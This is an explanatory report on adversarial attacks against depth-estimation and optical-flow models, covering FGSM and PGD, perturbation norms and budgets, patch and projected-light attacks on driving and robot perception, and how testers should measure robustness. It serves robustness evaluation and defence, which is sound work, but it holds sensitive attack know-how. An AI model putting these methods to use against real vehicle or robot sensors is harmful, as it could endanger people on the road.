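# Adversarial attacks on depth maps and optical flow: how to test models beyond ordinary images

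## What adversarial examples, depth maps and optical flow are

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. The most familiar examples are photographs that look unchanged to a person but that an image classifier (a model that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list) mislabels.

Depth maps and optical flow fields are grids of numbers, like photographs, but they record geometry instead of light. Each entry of a depth map is the distance from the camera to the surface at that pixel. Each entry of an optical flow field is a two-dimensional vector for the pixel's apparent motion between two video frames. Self-driving cars and robots need both kinds of information. Some models compute depth or flow from ordinary images, and others take depth or flow as input. Researchers call each kind of input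 data, such as colour images, depth maps or sound, a modality.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

Finding an adversarial example is a search under a constraint. Take a classifier g, an input x that g classifies correctly, and the correct label y. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ, an array of the same size as x, that solves this problem:

maximise L(g(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

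L is a loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse, and is often the loss that the developers minimised in training. The bound ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The last condition keeps every pixel value in the valid range. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives this formulation in slightly different notation. For a classifier, x + δ is an adversarial example only if the predicted label changes, however high the loss.

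In an older formulation, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) fixed the wrong label in advance and looked for the smallest perturbation that produces it. This works for labels because a label either changes or does not. Depth maps and flow fields have no such clear point of failure, since almost any perturbation shifts their values a little. Schmalfuss, Scholze and Bruhn (2022), in *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow*, therefore fix the maximum perturbation size and call an attack strong if it finds the most destructive perturbation within that limit. The formula above then applies to depth and flow with only the loss changed. For flow, the loss might be the distance between the predicted flow and the true flow.

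### Measuring the size of a change

The double bars in ‖δ‖ stand for a norm, a rule that turns the whole perturbation into one number. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three norms that attack research commonly uses. Suppose a grey image has three pixels, with brightness (0.50, 0.20, 0.80), and the attacker changes them to (0.53, 0.20, 0.76). The perturbation is then δ = (0.03, 0, −0.04).

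- The L0 norm counts the changed pixels. Here it is 2.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, √(0.03² + 0² + 0.04²) = 0.05.
- The L∞ norm is the largest change at any one pixel, here 0.04.

The choice of norm determines how much each extra change adds to the attacker's total. Under an L∞ budget of 0.04, the attacker could also move the untouched middle pixel by 0.04 without raising the total. Under L2, the same move would raise the total from 0.05 to 0.064. Under L0, it would add one pixel to the count, but that pixel could then go to black or white without adding more.

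Attack budgets can be misleading when compared across papers or image sizes. Some papers store pixel values from 0 to 255 and others from 0 to 1, so a budget of 8 in one paper equals about 0.031 in another. The L2 norm also grows with the size of the image. Changing every value by 0.01 gives an L2 norm of 0.1 in an image with a hundred values and 10 in an image with a million. Schmalfuss and colleagues correct for this by scaling their bound with the square root of the number of values.

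For photographs, all three norms roughly measure how noticeable a change is to a person, though Carlini and Wagner concede that none does so perfectly. On a depth map or flow field, ε would be a length in metres or a motion in pixels, and human eyesight can't guide the choice of a sensible value.

### One gradient attack, step by step

The simplest way to attack the maximisation problem is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It needs one pass forwards through the model and one pass back:

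x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The attacker runs the model on x and computes the loss. Backpropagation normally computes how the loss depends on the model's weights, but here the attacker uses it to compute ∇ₓL, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input pixels. The attacker then keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every pixel by ε in that direction.

The three pixels are again (0.50, 0.20, 0.80), with an L∞ budget of 0.04 and a gradient of (2.0, −0.5, 0.1). The gradient's signs are (+, −, +), so the attacked image is (0.54, 0.16, 0.84). If the loss were linear in the pixels, it would rise by 0.04 × (2.0 + 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.104. The third pixel barely affects the loss but still moves as far as the first, because L∞ limits each pixel separately and moving one doesn't reduce how far the others can move.

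The method works because a real image has many more pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues considered a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m. Moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by εmn, which grows with n even though each input still moves by only ε. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with ε = 0.007 and m = 0.01, the output moves by about 10.5. Random noise of the same size has no such effect because its contributions cancel on average, so tolerating noise is poor evidence that a model will tolerate attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply. On handwritten digits, FGSM with a large ε of 0.25 raised a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9%.

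A network is not exactly linear, however, and the gradient at x can be a bad guide at a distance of ε. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, took several small steps of size α instead and recomputed the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. For L∞, this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. For L2, it means scaling down any perturbation longer than ε to length ε. Pixel values must also stay within the valid range.

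With α = 0.02, the first step takes the three pixels to (0.52, 0.18, 0.82). If the new gradient is positive everywhere, the second step takes them to (0.54, 0.20, 0.84). This reverses the middle pixel's first move, which FGSM could not have done. If the next signs are (+, +, −), the third step gives (0.56, 0.22, 0.82). The first pixel is now 0.06 from its starting value, so the projection moves it back to 0.54.

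The method's inventors called it the basic iterative method, and others call it I-FGSM, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) treats it as the L∞ version of projected gradient descent (PGD). In practice, PGD usually also starts from random points within the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together. They took this as evidence that an attack using only gradients would rarely do much better.

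The strength of I-FGSM depends heavily on its step size and number of steps. Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by one brightness level out of 255 per step and, for a budget of 16 levels, ran 20 steps, four more than needed to reach the edge of the budget. Schmalfuss and colleagues object to versions that stop after exactly ε/α steps (the budget divided by the step size), because the attack can reach the edge only on its last step and has no steps left to search along it. This weakens the attack, which makes the model look robust.

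AutoAttack, a package by Croce and Hein, removes most of this tuning by combining four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the model's scores. The other two have different designs, and one of them needs no gradients. In tests on more than 50 published classifiers, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported in all but two cases. AutoAttack's standard losses compare class scores, so a tester cannot apply it unchanged to a model that outputs a depth map or a flow field.

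### Kinds of attack

A threat model is a description of what an attacker knows, what they can change and what they want. Most of the field's terms describe one of these three things.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and gradients. FGSM and PGD, in the form described above, are white-box attacks. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), defines the term more broadly as full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and says that testing under this strong assumption shows how the system fares against a worst-case adversary. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to weights or gradients. Attackers usually either send the model many inputs and learn from the outputs, or build a perturbation on a substitute model and hope it transfers to the real one. NIST calls the cases in between gray-box, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but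 not the weights.

A targeted attack pushes the output towards a chosen result, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong result. The difference matters less with a classifier, because a tester can run a targeted attack for every wrong label and keep the best, as Carlini and Wagner point out. There are too many possible flow fields to try them all, so the tester has to pick a target. Common choices are zero motion everywhere or the original motion reversed.

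A universal perturbation is a single perturbation that works on many inputs. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that one faint pattern can make a classifier mislabel most natural photographs it is added to. Such a pattern is often less effective on a given image than a perturbation made for that image alone. In *Attacking Optical Flow*, Ranjan, Janai and colleagues (2019) instead use "universal" for a patch optimised against several networks at once. In this report, "universal" means that a perturbation works on many inputs, and "transfer" means that it works on other models.

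A patch attack changes one small region but can change the pixels inside it by any amount, which amounts to an L0 budget. A global attack may alter every pixel, but only within a norm bound. Patches suit the physical world because an attacker can print one and place it in a scene. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, put a printed patch on a table, and a classifier labelled the photograph a toaster with 99% confidence. Global perturbations can also survive printing. Kurakin and colleagues photographed printed adversarial images with a phone, and a classifier still got a large fraction of them wrong.

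In an adaptive attack, the attacker optimises against the model and its defence together. NIST asks for adaptive attacks in any evaluation of a defence because stronger attacks have repeatedly broken published defences.

Several of these labels can apply to the same attack. For example, the white-box patch attack by Ranjan and colleagues is universal because they optimise the patch over many video frames, and targeted because they try to reverse the flow.

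### Depth maps

A depth map can come from a single photograph, a stereo pair or an active sensor. A single photograph does not determine distance, because all points along one line of sight land on the same pixel. A network that estimates depth from one image therefore has to rely on patterns in its training data, such as the usual size of a car.

A stereo pair supplies the missing geometry. Two cameras point in the same direction with a distance b, the baseline, between them. Let a point lie at depth Z and at sideways position X as measured from the left camera. With focal length f in pixels, it appears at horizontal position x₁ = fX/Z in the left image. The right camera is b further along, so there the point appears at x₂ = f(X − b)/Z. Subtracting gives the disparity, d = x₁ − x₂ = bf/Z, and hence

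Z = bf/d

With a baseline of 0.5 m and a focal length of 700 pixels, a disparity of 35 pixels means a depth of 10 m and a disparity of 7 pixels means 50 m. Because depth is inversely proportional to disparity, the same disparity error causes a much larger depth error for distant objects. A disparity estimate one pixel too low turns 10 m into 10.3 m, but 50 m into 58.3 m. A stereo model can therefore look much better or worse under attack depending on whether the tester measures errors in pixels of disparity or in metres of depth.

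The geometry is exact, and the hard part is finding which pixel in the right image corresponds to which pixel in the left. Rectification makes this easier by first warping both images so that corresponding points lie on the same row. *A Global Adversarial Attack on Scene Flow* (Hasenbalg, 2023) describes rectification and the classical matching methods.

An active sensor measures depth without matching points between images. Lidar, the most common example in driving research, emits laser beams and times their reflections. The resulting depth map is sparse, with no measurement at many pixels. Lidar also supplies reference values for tests. KITTI, a widely used set of driving scenes, derives its true flow from a laser scanner, and only about half of the pixels have a value, according to *FlowNet* (Fischer, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2015).

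### Optical flow and its error

Optical flow assigns each pixel a vector (u, v): the content at position (x, y) in one frame appears at (x + u, y + v) in the next. Classical methods rest on brightness constancy, the assumption that a point keeps its brightness as it moves:

I(x, y, t) = I(x + u, y + v, t + 1)

This gives one equation per pixel for two unknowns, which is not enough to determine the flow. On a blank wall, any number of vectors satisfy the equation. Classical methods add a further assumption, usually that neighbouring pixels move alike, while neural networks learn from examples how to choose a vector. The assumption that brightness stays constant also fails when a shadow passes or a lamp comes on. Flow is apparent motion, which can differ from how the objects in the scene actually move.

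The standard error measure is the endpoint error (EPE), which some papers call the average endpoint error (AEE). It is the length of the difference between two flow vectors, averaged over all pixels. Suppose the true vector at one pixel is (4, 3), four pixels across and three down, and the model predicts (0, 0). The error there is √((4 − 0)² + (3 − 0)²) = √25 = 5 pixels. If the image has ten pixels and the other nine are exactly right, its EPE is only 0.5 pixels, so a low average can hide large errors in a small region.

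An attack with a zero-motion target tries to make the model predict (0, 0) everywhere. If it succeeds completely, the endpoint error (EPE) against the true flow equals the average length of the true motion vectors. In a slow scene the EPE is then small, even though the model has missed all the motion.

### How a network matches two images

Stereo matching and optical flow both require finding where a patch of one image appears in another, and many networks do this with a correlation layer. Fischer and colleagues introduced one for flow in FlowNet. Two identical branches first convert each image into a feature map, which holds a list of numbers at each position describing the surrounding patch. The correlation layer then multiplies the features at a position in the first map entry by entry with those at a candidate position in the second, and adds up the products. If the features are (1, 0)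 and two candidates have (0.2, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1), the scores are 0.2 and 0.9, so the second candidate is the better match. The layer has no trainable weights. Comparing every pair of positions would take too much computation, so FlowNet compares each position only with every second position up to 20 away in each direction, which gives 21 × 21 = 441 candidates. In a rectified stereo pair, the match lies on the same row, so searching that row is enough. Later layers turn the scores into a flow field or a disparity map. All these steps are differentiable, so an attacker can follow the gradient from the final error back through the scores to the pixels of both images, and change the pixels until a wrong candidate scores higher than the right one.

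## Why most attack research has used images

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace research on attacks against machine learning to 2004, when researchers showed that a few changes to a spam email could get it past a linear filter while leaving it readable. Images became the main target after December 2013, when *Intriguing properties of neural networks* introduced adversarial examples for deep image classifiers.

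Most attacks now change a colour image, and most of the attacked models output a class label. Networks that estimate depth or flow usually differ from this pattern only in their output, because they still take camera images as input. Models that take a depth map or flow field as input differ in their input as well.

### The first attacks on depth and flow

The earliest attack on depth estimation seems to date from January 2018, when Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu published *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*. They built universal perturbations for classifiers, for segmentation networks (which label every pixel) and for Monodepth, a network that estimates depth from one photograph. Ranjan and colleagues published the first attack on optical flow in October 2019.

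Later depth papers tended to overlook the 2018 result. In November 2019, Hu and Okatani (2019) ran I-FGSM against a depth network in *Analysis of Deep Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation Through Adversarial Attacks* and wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had reported this weakness. In March 2020, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation* that no existing work had studied such attacks, shortly before discussing both earlier papers. Three more papers appeared that year: *Monocular Depth Estimators* (2020) in May, *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction* (2020) in June and *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks* (2020) in October. Attacks on depth had begun by 2018 but became a steady line of work in 2020.

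The first attacks on depth models therefore came about four years after the first attacks on deep image classifiers, and the first attacks on flow models came nearly six years after. Part of the delay for flow was because FlowNet, the first network to learn flow end to end, dates from 2015, so for the first two years there was no comparable flow network to attack.

### What surveys and paper counts cover

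The clearest figures are for physical attacks, which alter the scene or the camera instead of a digital file. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) lists 46 methods. One attacks optical flow estimation, one depth estimation, one crowd counting and one segmentation. The other 42 target models that classify, detect or identify things. Two of the 46 hide people from thermal cameras, but none targets a model that takes a depth map or a flow field as input.

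Wei and colleagues concluded that flow and depth generally had one attack method each. That count was already slightly low, since *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks* had included physical tests two years earlier, and it is now well out of date. For depth, *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) presents a physical attack and cites three others from 2024 alone. For flow, the reference list of *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) contains four robustness papers besides that of Ranjan and colleagues, and *Physically Real-time Infrared Attack against Optical Flow Estimation Networks* (2026) adds another.

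Broader surveys still centre on classification. In *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) give it two main sections because they consider it the most representative kind of traditional attack. In *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) complain that attack research neglects even object detection, which also outputs class labels. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) makes the same complaint about surveys of attacks and defences.

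*Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) sorts existing attacks by the modality the attacker changes and the modality the attack affects. Its grid includes only text, images, video and audio.

The newest count is much larger but cruder. According to Waseda University's *New pages*, Nicholas Carlini's list of papers on adversarial examples had 13,697 entries when it stopped in September 2025. Waseda University continues the list with a text classifier trained on those entries, and had found 2,806 more papers by 1 September 2026. The continuation groups papers by month and not by task, so it doesn't show what share of them cover depth or optical flow. Among the August 2026 papers that the classifier scored at 60% or higher, no title mentions depth estimation or optical flow. Titles undercount relevant papers, though, since one of those papers attacks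 the Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer, a network whose outputs include depth maps.

### A wrong class is easier to define than a wrong depth

With a classifier, an attacker can simply report how many labels changed. Mopuri and colleagues point out that for other tasks it is unclear what counts as fooling the model. They propose a generalised fooling rate. Let M be a performance measure that runs from 0 to a best value R. Let ŷ be the model's output on the clean image and ŷ′ its output on the attacked one. Then

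GFR(M) = (R − M(ŷ′, ŷ)) / R

For a classifier, M can be the share of images that keep their label. If 30 out of 100 do, the rate is (1 − 0.3)/1 = 0.7. For depth, M could be the share of pixels whose predicted distance stays within a factor of 1.25 of the clean prediction. An attack that turns 10 m into 12 m at every pixel then has a rate of 0, while one that turns 10 m into 13 m has a rate of 1. The tester has to choose this threshold, and the rate depends on it.

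The choice of threshold affects how severe an attack appears. When Hu and Okatani attacked their depth network with a budget of 0.05, the share of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth fell from 84% to 25%, while the share within a factor of 1.56 fell from 97% to 57%.

All this makes results harder to report but hardly makes attacks harder to build. Zhang and colleagues took FGSM, I-FGSM and a version with momentum from classification and replaced the loss with one for depth. The order in which researchers attacked different tasks also only partly supports the explanation. They attacked segmentation and detection before depth, which fits the explanation, but also pose estimation, which outputs positions. Segmentation has a right or wrong answer at every pixel, yet the 2022 survey lists no more physical attacks on it than on depth or flow.

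### Small colour changes stand in for invisible ones

A perturbation that nobody can see doesn't change what a photograph shows, so the correct label stays the same. Researchers can therefore use a norm bound on the pixel values instead of testing with human viewers, and they can change the model's input directly. In other fields, attackers have to keep a spam message readable or malware working, and they need some idea of which features the classifier extracts from the file. Biggio and Roli note that for an image network, the features are the pixels.

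This is a good explanation for why so few attacks perturb depth maps and flow fields as inputs, where eyesight doesn't help in setting a sensible perturbation budget. It doesn't explain why so few attacks target models that estimate depth or flow from photographs. Zhang and colleagues could use the ordinary L∞ bound on colour values, because an invisible perturbation to a photograph doesn't change the true distances, just as it doesn't change the true label.

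The aim of keeping changes invisible also doesn't explain the imbalance among physical attacks. Wei and colleagues observe that these attacks need changes large enough for a camera to pick up, so their designers have mostly given up on invisibility. They still targeted classifiers and detectors far more often than depth or optical flow models.

### Classifiers and labels are plentiful

The experiments by Mopuri and colleagues show that models and test images were scarcer for depth estimation than for classification in 2018. They tested classification attacks on six pretrained networks with 50,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and depth attacks on two versions of one network with 697 images.

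For flow, labels are scarce. No dataset of natural images had a true flow vector at every pixel when Ranjan and colleagues wrote their paper, and KITTI 2015 has only 200 annotated training pairs. Ranjan and colleagues avoided the problem by using the network's own prediction on clean frames as the reference and optimising the patch to turn the predicted vectors away from it. This let them use about 32,000 unlabelled frames.

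They still needed the 200 annotated pairs to measure the endpoint error (EPE). Without any labels, a tester can measure how far the output moves but not how wrong it is. By that measure, a model that predicted zero motion for every input would look perfectly robust. The shortage of labels therefore limits the evaluation more than the attack.

Attacks on depth estimation were rare, even though labels for depth were never as scarce. The KITTI depth dataset that Zhang and colleagues used has 85,898 training images, with lidar distances at about 30% of the pixels. Hu and Okatani had about 50,000 pairs of photographs and depth maps from NYU-v2, a set of indoor scenes.

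### Matching looked like a poor target

Schrodi, Saikia and Brox (2021) write in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks* that for a while, correspondence problems such as optical flow and stereo matching did not seem like good targets for attacks. They contrast these problems with recognition tasks, where the output depends directly on the features of one image.

They cite nobody who held this view and give no reason for it. One plausible reason is that if an attacker pastes the same pattern at the same place in both frames, the pattern matches itself. A matching method should then estimate zero motion there and work normally elsewhere. According to Ranjan and colleagues, classical flow methods do estimate zero motion over such a patch.

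The view was partly right. Patches badly disrupted some flow networks but barely affected others, and Schrodi and colleagues found flow networks robust to universal perturbations spread over the whole image. But the view can explain only why there was less attack research on flow and stereo. It doesn't apply to depth estimation from a single image, which Schrodi and colleagues count as a recognition task rather than a matching task.

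Single-image depth is the hardest case for all four explanations, because by 2018 it had pretrained networks and plenty of labels, its input was photographs, and existing attacks needed only a new loss. The likeliest remaining cause is that researchers who want to compare a new attack with older ones need the same models and error measures, and most of those suit classifiers. AutoAttack, for example, uses losses based on class scores. This is a guess from the dates and datasets, and none of these papers tests it.

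### When an attack on the image is the right test

The imbalance matters less when a system computes depth or flow from camera frames, because an attacker outside the system can't edit the depth map. They can alter an object, the camera or something between the two, and each change reaches the model through the image. Ranjan and colleagues suggest placing a patch on the car's windscreen, on a traffic sign or on another vehicle. In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2025), Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues projected light onto an object and made parts of objects disappear from the estimated scene.

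In such a system, a budget in metres of depth only makes sense for an attacker who has already broken into the computer, and who probably has easier ways to cause harm. Attacking the image is the better test, as long as the tester measures the resulting error in depth or flow rather than relying on a classifier's accuracy under the same attack.

The argument fails for active depth sensors. Lidar measures distance with its own laser light, so a colour pattern that misleads a camera network need not change the measured distance. To attack the sensor, an attacker has to interfere with the returning light. This produces wrong distances, missing points or extra points, which a bound on colour values does not describe.

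It also fails for depth maps and flow fields that a system stores or transmits. A robot may send its depth maps to a remote computer, and a video archive may keep precomputed flow. Anyone who can write to the file or the connection can put any value at any pixel. An attack through the photograph can only produce depth maps or flow fields that the estimating network can output, so testing only with photographs would underestimate the attacker.

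## Deciding what the attacker can change, and by how much

Before choosing a perturbation budget, a tester has to find out what role depth or flow plays in the system, because that determines which numbers the attacker can change. Depth or flow can be the model's output, its direct input, or an intermediate result that one part of the system computes from camera frames and another part uses.

### Output, direct input or intermediate result

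When a model outputs depth or flow, the attacker changes the camera images, so the usual limits on image changes still work, and only the error must be measured in different units. For example, Zhang and colleagues' targeted attack pushes the estimated depth of one chosen object towards a preset value, which could make a rider ahead of a car seem farther away.

*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* distinguishes between changing the scene and changing the camera, the two options for an attacker who can't edit image files. The attacker can change the scene with a patch or poster, or change the camera by scratching its lens. The scratch spreads the light of a bright lamp into a streak, which shifts the estimated distance of an object. Neither attack has a natural ε, so a tester would have to limit the size of the patch or scratch instead.

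Stereo and flow models take two images, and the tester has to decide whether the attacker can change each one independently. An attacker who edits the image files can do so, and Schmalfuss and colleagues allow a different perturbation in each frame under one shared bound. A printed pattern gives the attacker less freedom, because both cameras of a stereo pair see the same print. Researchers call this constraint photometric consistency, and *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) criticizes earlier work for violating it.

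Light aimed at the cameras is an exception. In *DoubleStar*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2021) directed two light sources at a stereo camera. Each source looked brighter to one lens than to the other, so the matching algorithm treated two different lights as one object and calculated a false distance. A tester who requires photometric consistency would rule this attack out.

To alter a depth map that a model takes as direct input, an attacker must either have access to the data or change the shape of the scene. Zheng, Demetrio and colleagues (2023), in *Hardening RGB-D Object Recognition Systems against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, studied a classifier that reads a colour image together with a depth map. They point out that changing every pixel would mean interfering with the camera sensor or with the images on their way to the model. An attacker can print a colour patch, but a depth patch would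 have to be a solid object of the right shape, so they used patches only on the colour image. This is reasonable for an outside attacker, but it does not show how the classifier would respond to someone who can edit the depth map.

Sometimes the person making the changes has that access. *Multimodal Adversarial Quality Policy for Safe Grasping* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses adversarial patches to keep a robot arm from grasping at human hands. The robot's own software adds the patches to the colour and depth images wherever it finds a hand, so nobody has to print or build anything.

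For intermediate results, the clearest example is Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks for Optical Flow-Based Action Recognition Classifiers*. The system they attacked takes 11 video frames, computes the ten flow fields between them and classifies the action from the flow. An attacker who backpropagates only through the classifier learns how to change the flow, but has no way to insert that change, because the system computes the flow internally. Inkawhich and colleagues therefore put FlowNet 2.0, a successor to FlowNet, in front of the classifier and used the chain rule:

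∂C/∂(frame) = ∂C/∂(flow) · ∂(flow)/∂(frame)

C is the classifier's loss. Every frame except the first and last affects two flow fields, so the gradient of C with respect to that frame is the sum of two such products. Many action classifiers use older flow algorithms that are hard to differentiate. To attack these classifiers, Inkawhich and colleagues computed the perturbation with FlowNet 2.0 and relied on it to transfer.

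A tester can also perturb the intermediate flow directly to see how sensitive the classifier is, but the result is not a worst case for the whole system. An attacker who changes the frames may be able to shift the estimated flow by much more than the tester's flow budget, and may also be unable to produce the exact pattern that the direct attack found.

### What 8/255 means in metres and pixels

A common L∞ budget for photographs is 8/255 of the full range of pixel values. On a depth map or flow field, the physical size of that change depends on the range that the developer scaled to 0–1:

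physical change = (8/255) × (largest value − smallest value)

- On a depth map scaled to 0–10 m, the attacker can move each point by 0.31 m.
- On a depth map scaled to 0–80 m, the attacker can move each point by 2.5 m.
- On flow clipped to between −20 and 20 pixels, the attacker can change each component of a vector by 1.25 pixels.

The physical change that a given ε allows depends on how the input is scaled. Inkawhich and colleagues clip flow at ±20 pixels and store it as greyscale images. *Using Depth for Pixel-Wise Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Crowd Counting* (Liu, Salzmann and Fua, 2019) scales depths of 0–20 m to 0–1, so a perturbation of 8/255 would change depth by 0.63 m. A benchmark that applies one ε to several modalities therefore tests against attackers of very different strength.

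The same change also matters more where the depth or motion is small. An attacker who can change depth by up to 2.5 m can make a pedestrian at 3 m appear at 5.5 m, but can hardly affect a building at 70 m. If the attacker can change each component of the flow by up to 1.25 pixels, they can erase a motion of (1, 1) but only slightly shorten one of (15, 0).

A model with several types of input may need a different budget for each. Hasenbalg attacked RAFT-3D, a network that estimates three-dimensional motion from two images and two disparity maps. The network's image values centre near zero, while its disparities run from 0 to about 150, so Hasenbalg set an average bound of 0.01 for images and 0.1 for disparity maps. The attack penalised perturbations above these bounds but did not prevent them. In the setting Hasenbalg judged reasonable after trials on 20 scenes, the root-mean-square change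 to the first disparity map was 4.74, about 47 times the bound. Testers should therefore report the actual size of a perturbation as well as its intended limit.

Preprocessing can also change what a budget means. The classifier that Zheng and colleagues studied takes an image whose colours encode surface normals, the directions in which surfaces face, rather than distances. Suppose a camera with a focal length of 720 pixels faces a flat wall 7.2 m away, so that neighbouring pixels show points 1 cm apart. An attacker who moves one point 1 cm closer tilts the surface between it and its neighbour by 45 degrees, but moving the whole wall 31 cm closer leaves the normals unchanged.

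### Depth, disparity or log depth

A tester can set the budget in metres of depth, pixels of disparity or the logarithm of depth. KITTI's stereo cameras have a baseline b of 0.54 m, and the focal length f here is 721 pixels, so a point with a disparity of d pixels has a depth in metres of Z = bf/d = 389/d. A point at 10 m has a disparity of 38.9 pixels. If the attacker adds one pixel of disparity, the point moves to about 9.75 m. A point at 50 m has a disparity of 7.8 pixels, and the same change moves it to about 44 m.

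A budget on log depth limits the ratio between the old and new distance. With a budget of 0.025, the attacker can move any point by up to about 2.5% of its distance.

The table compares three budgets that allow nearly the same change at 10 m. Each entry is the maximum distance an attacker can move a point towards the camera.

| Budget | Point at 2 m | Point at 10 m | Point at 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
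| 0.25 m of depth | 0.25 m | 0.25 m | 0.25 m |
| 0.025 of log depth | 0.05 m | 0.25 m | 1.2 m |
| 1 pixel of disparity | 0.01 m | 0.25 m | 5.7 m |

Whether the budget limits depth or disparity therefore determines the distances at which an attack can do damage. A robot that brakes for obstacles 2 m away would look almost immune under the disparity budget, since the attacker could change their apparent distance by only a centimetre. The depth budget would allow a change of 12%. For a car that has to judge traffic at 50 m, the disparity budget is the harder test.

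### What makes a perturbed map implausible

A perturbation can stay within its budget and still produce a map that no sensor would produce. Missing measurements are the simplest example. Software for Intel's RealSense depth cameras sets a pixel to zero when the camera can't estimate its depth, according to *An Experimental Assessment of Depth Estimation in Transparent and Translucent Scenes*. An attack that adds 0.05 m to such a pixel turns a missing measurement into a surface 5 cm from the lens. Conversely, deleting a measurement at 4 m counts as a change of 4 m, which almost any L∞ budget rules out, even though real cameras often lose pixels.

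*Outdoor Characterization and Geometry-Aware Error Modelling of an RGB-D Stereo Camera* (Rossi, Cioccolo and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a RealSense D455 returned no depth for pixels on a flat panel 4 m away. At midday, depth was missing for 7% of the panel's pixels in the camera's high-density mode and 38% in its high-accuracy mode. On a cloudy evening around sunset, the figures were 68% and 99%. The robustness benchmark in *Scalable Benchmarking and Robust Learning for Noise-Free Ego-Motion and 3D Reconstruction* (2025) removes 10% to 30% of depth values at random, so its most severe setting is milder than some ordinary outdoor conditions.

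Quantisation also limits the values a real depth map can contain. Microsoft's Kinect, an early consumer depth camera, stores disparity in 1,024 levels. Khoshelham and Oude Elberink (2012), in *Accuracy and Resolution of Kinect Depth Data for Indoor Mapping Applications*, found that neighbouring levels are about 2 mm apart in depth at 1 m, 2.5 cm apart at 3 m and 7 cm apart at 5 m. If an attack moves a point at 5 m by 1 cm, rounding to the nearest level can undo the change. The tester should round the perturbed map and run the model again, because an attack that works on unrounded values may fail after rounding.

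Gradient attacks also tend to break up smooth surfaces. Under a budget of 0.31 m, FGSM can push two neighbouring pixels on a flat wall in opposite directions and leave them 0.63 m apart in depth. Real sensor errors are more regular. *PRISM* (2026) simulates depth-sensor noise based on the surface and the physics of the sensor, and argues in its conclusion against purely random noise. Independent Gaussian noise at each pixel, which the benchmark above also includes, is therefore a poor guide to which perturbed maps look real.

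Scene geometry also constrains flow. If only the camera moves, the depth map and the camera's motion determine every flow vector. RAFT-3D uses the same relation when it places each pixel in space using its depth, moves the point and projects it back into the image. For example, if a camera with a focal length of 721 pixels slides 0.1 m sideways in front of a flat wall 10 m away, every point on the wall moves 721 × 0.1/10 = 7.2 pixels. If an attacker adds 1.25 pixels at one point and subtracts 1.25 at the next, the two vectors correspond to points 8.5 m and 12.1 m away. No pair of frames of that wall would show such motion. People and vehicles that move on their own loosen the constraint but don't remove it. A system that keeps the frames can also follow each vector from the first frame to the second and check whether the colours match.

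Finally, an attack can make depth and colour disagree. If an attacker erases a box from the depth map alone, the box's edges remain in the photograph. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2021) criticises an earlier attack for perturbing lidar and camera data independently, since there may be no physical object that would produce both changes.

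A defender can use such disagreement to detect attacks. Liu and colleagues trained a network to estimate both crowd density and depth from the same photograph, then compared its depth estimate with a trusted reference. They treated a large relative error at a pixel as a sign of tampering. They also tested an attacker who knew about the check and tried to change the density without changing the depth, and they report that this attacker could not do much damage undetected. But their attacks used 19 steps by default, so a stronger attacker might do better. Any such check also has to tolerate some disagreement that occurs without an attack. On the Kinect, lens distortion alone can misalign colour and depth by 8 cm at a distance of 5 m, and an attacker can hide changes within that tolerance.

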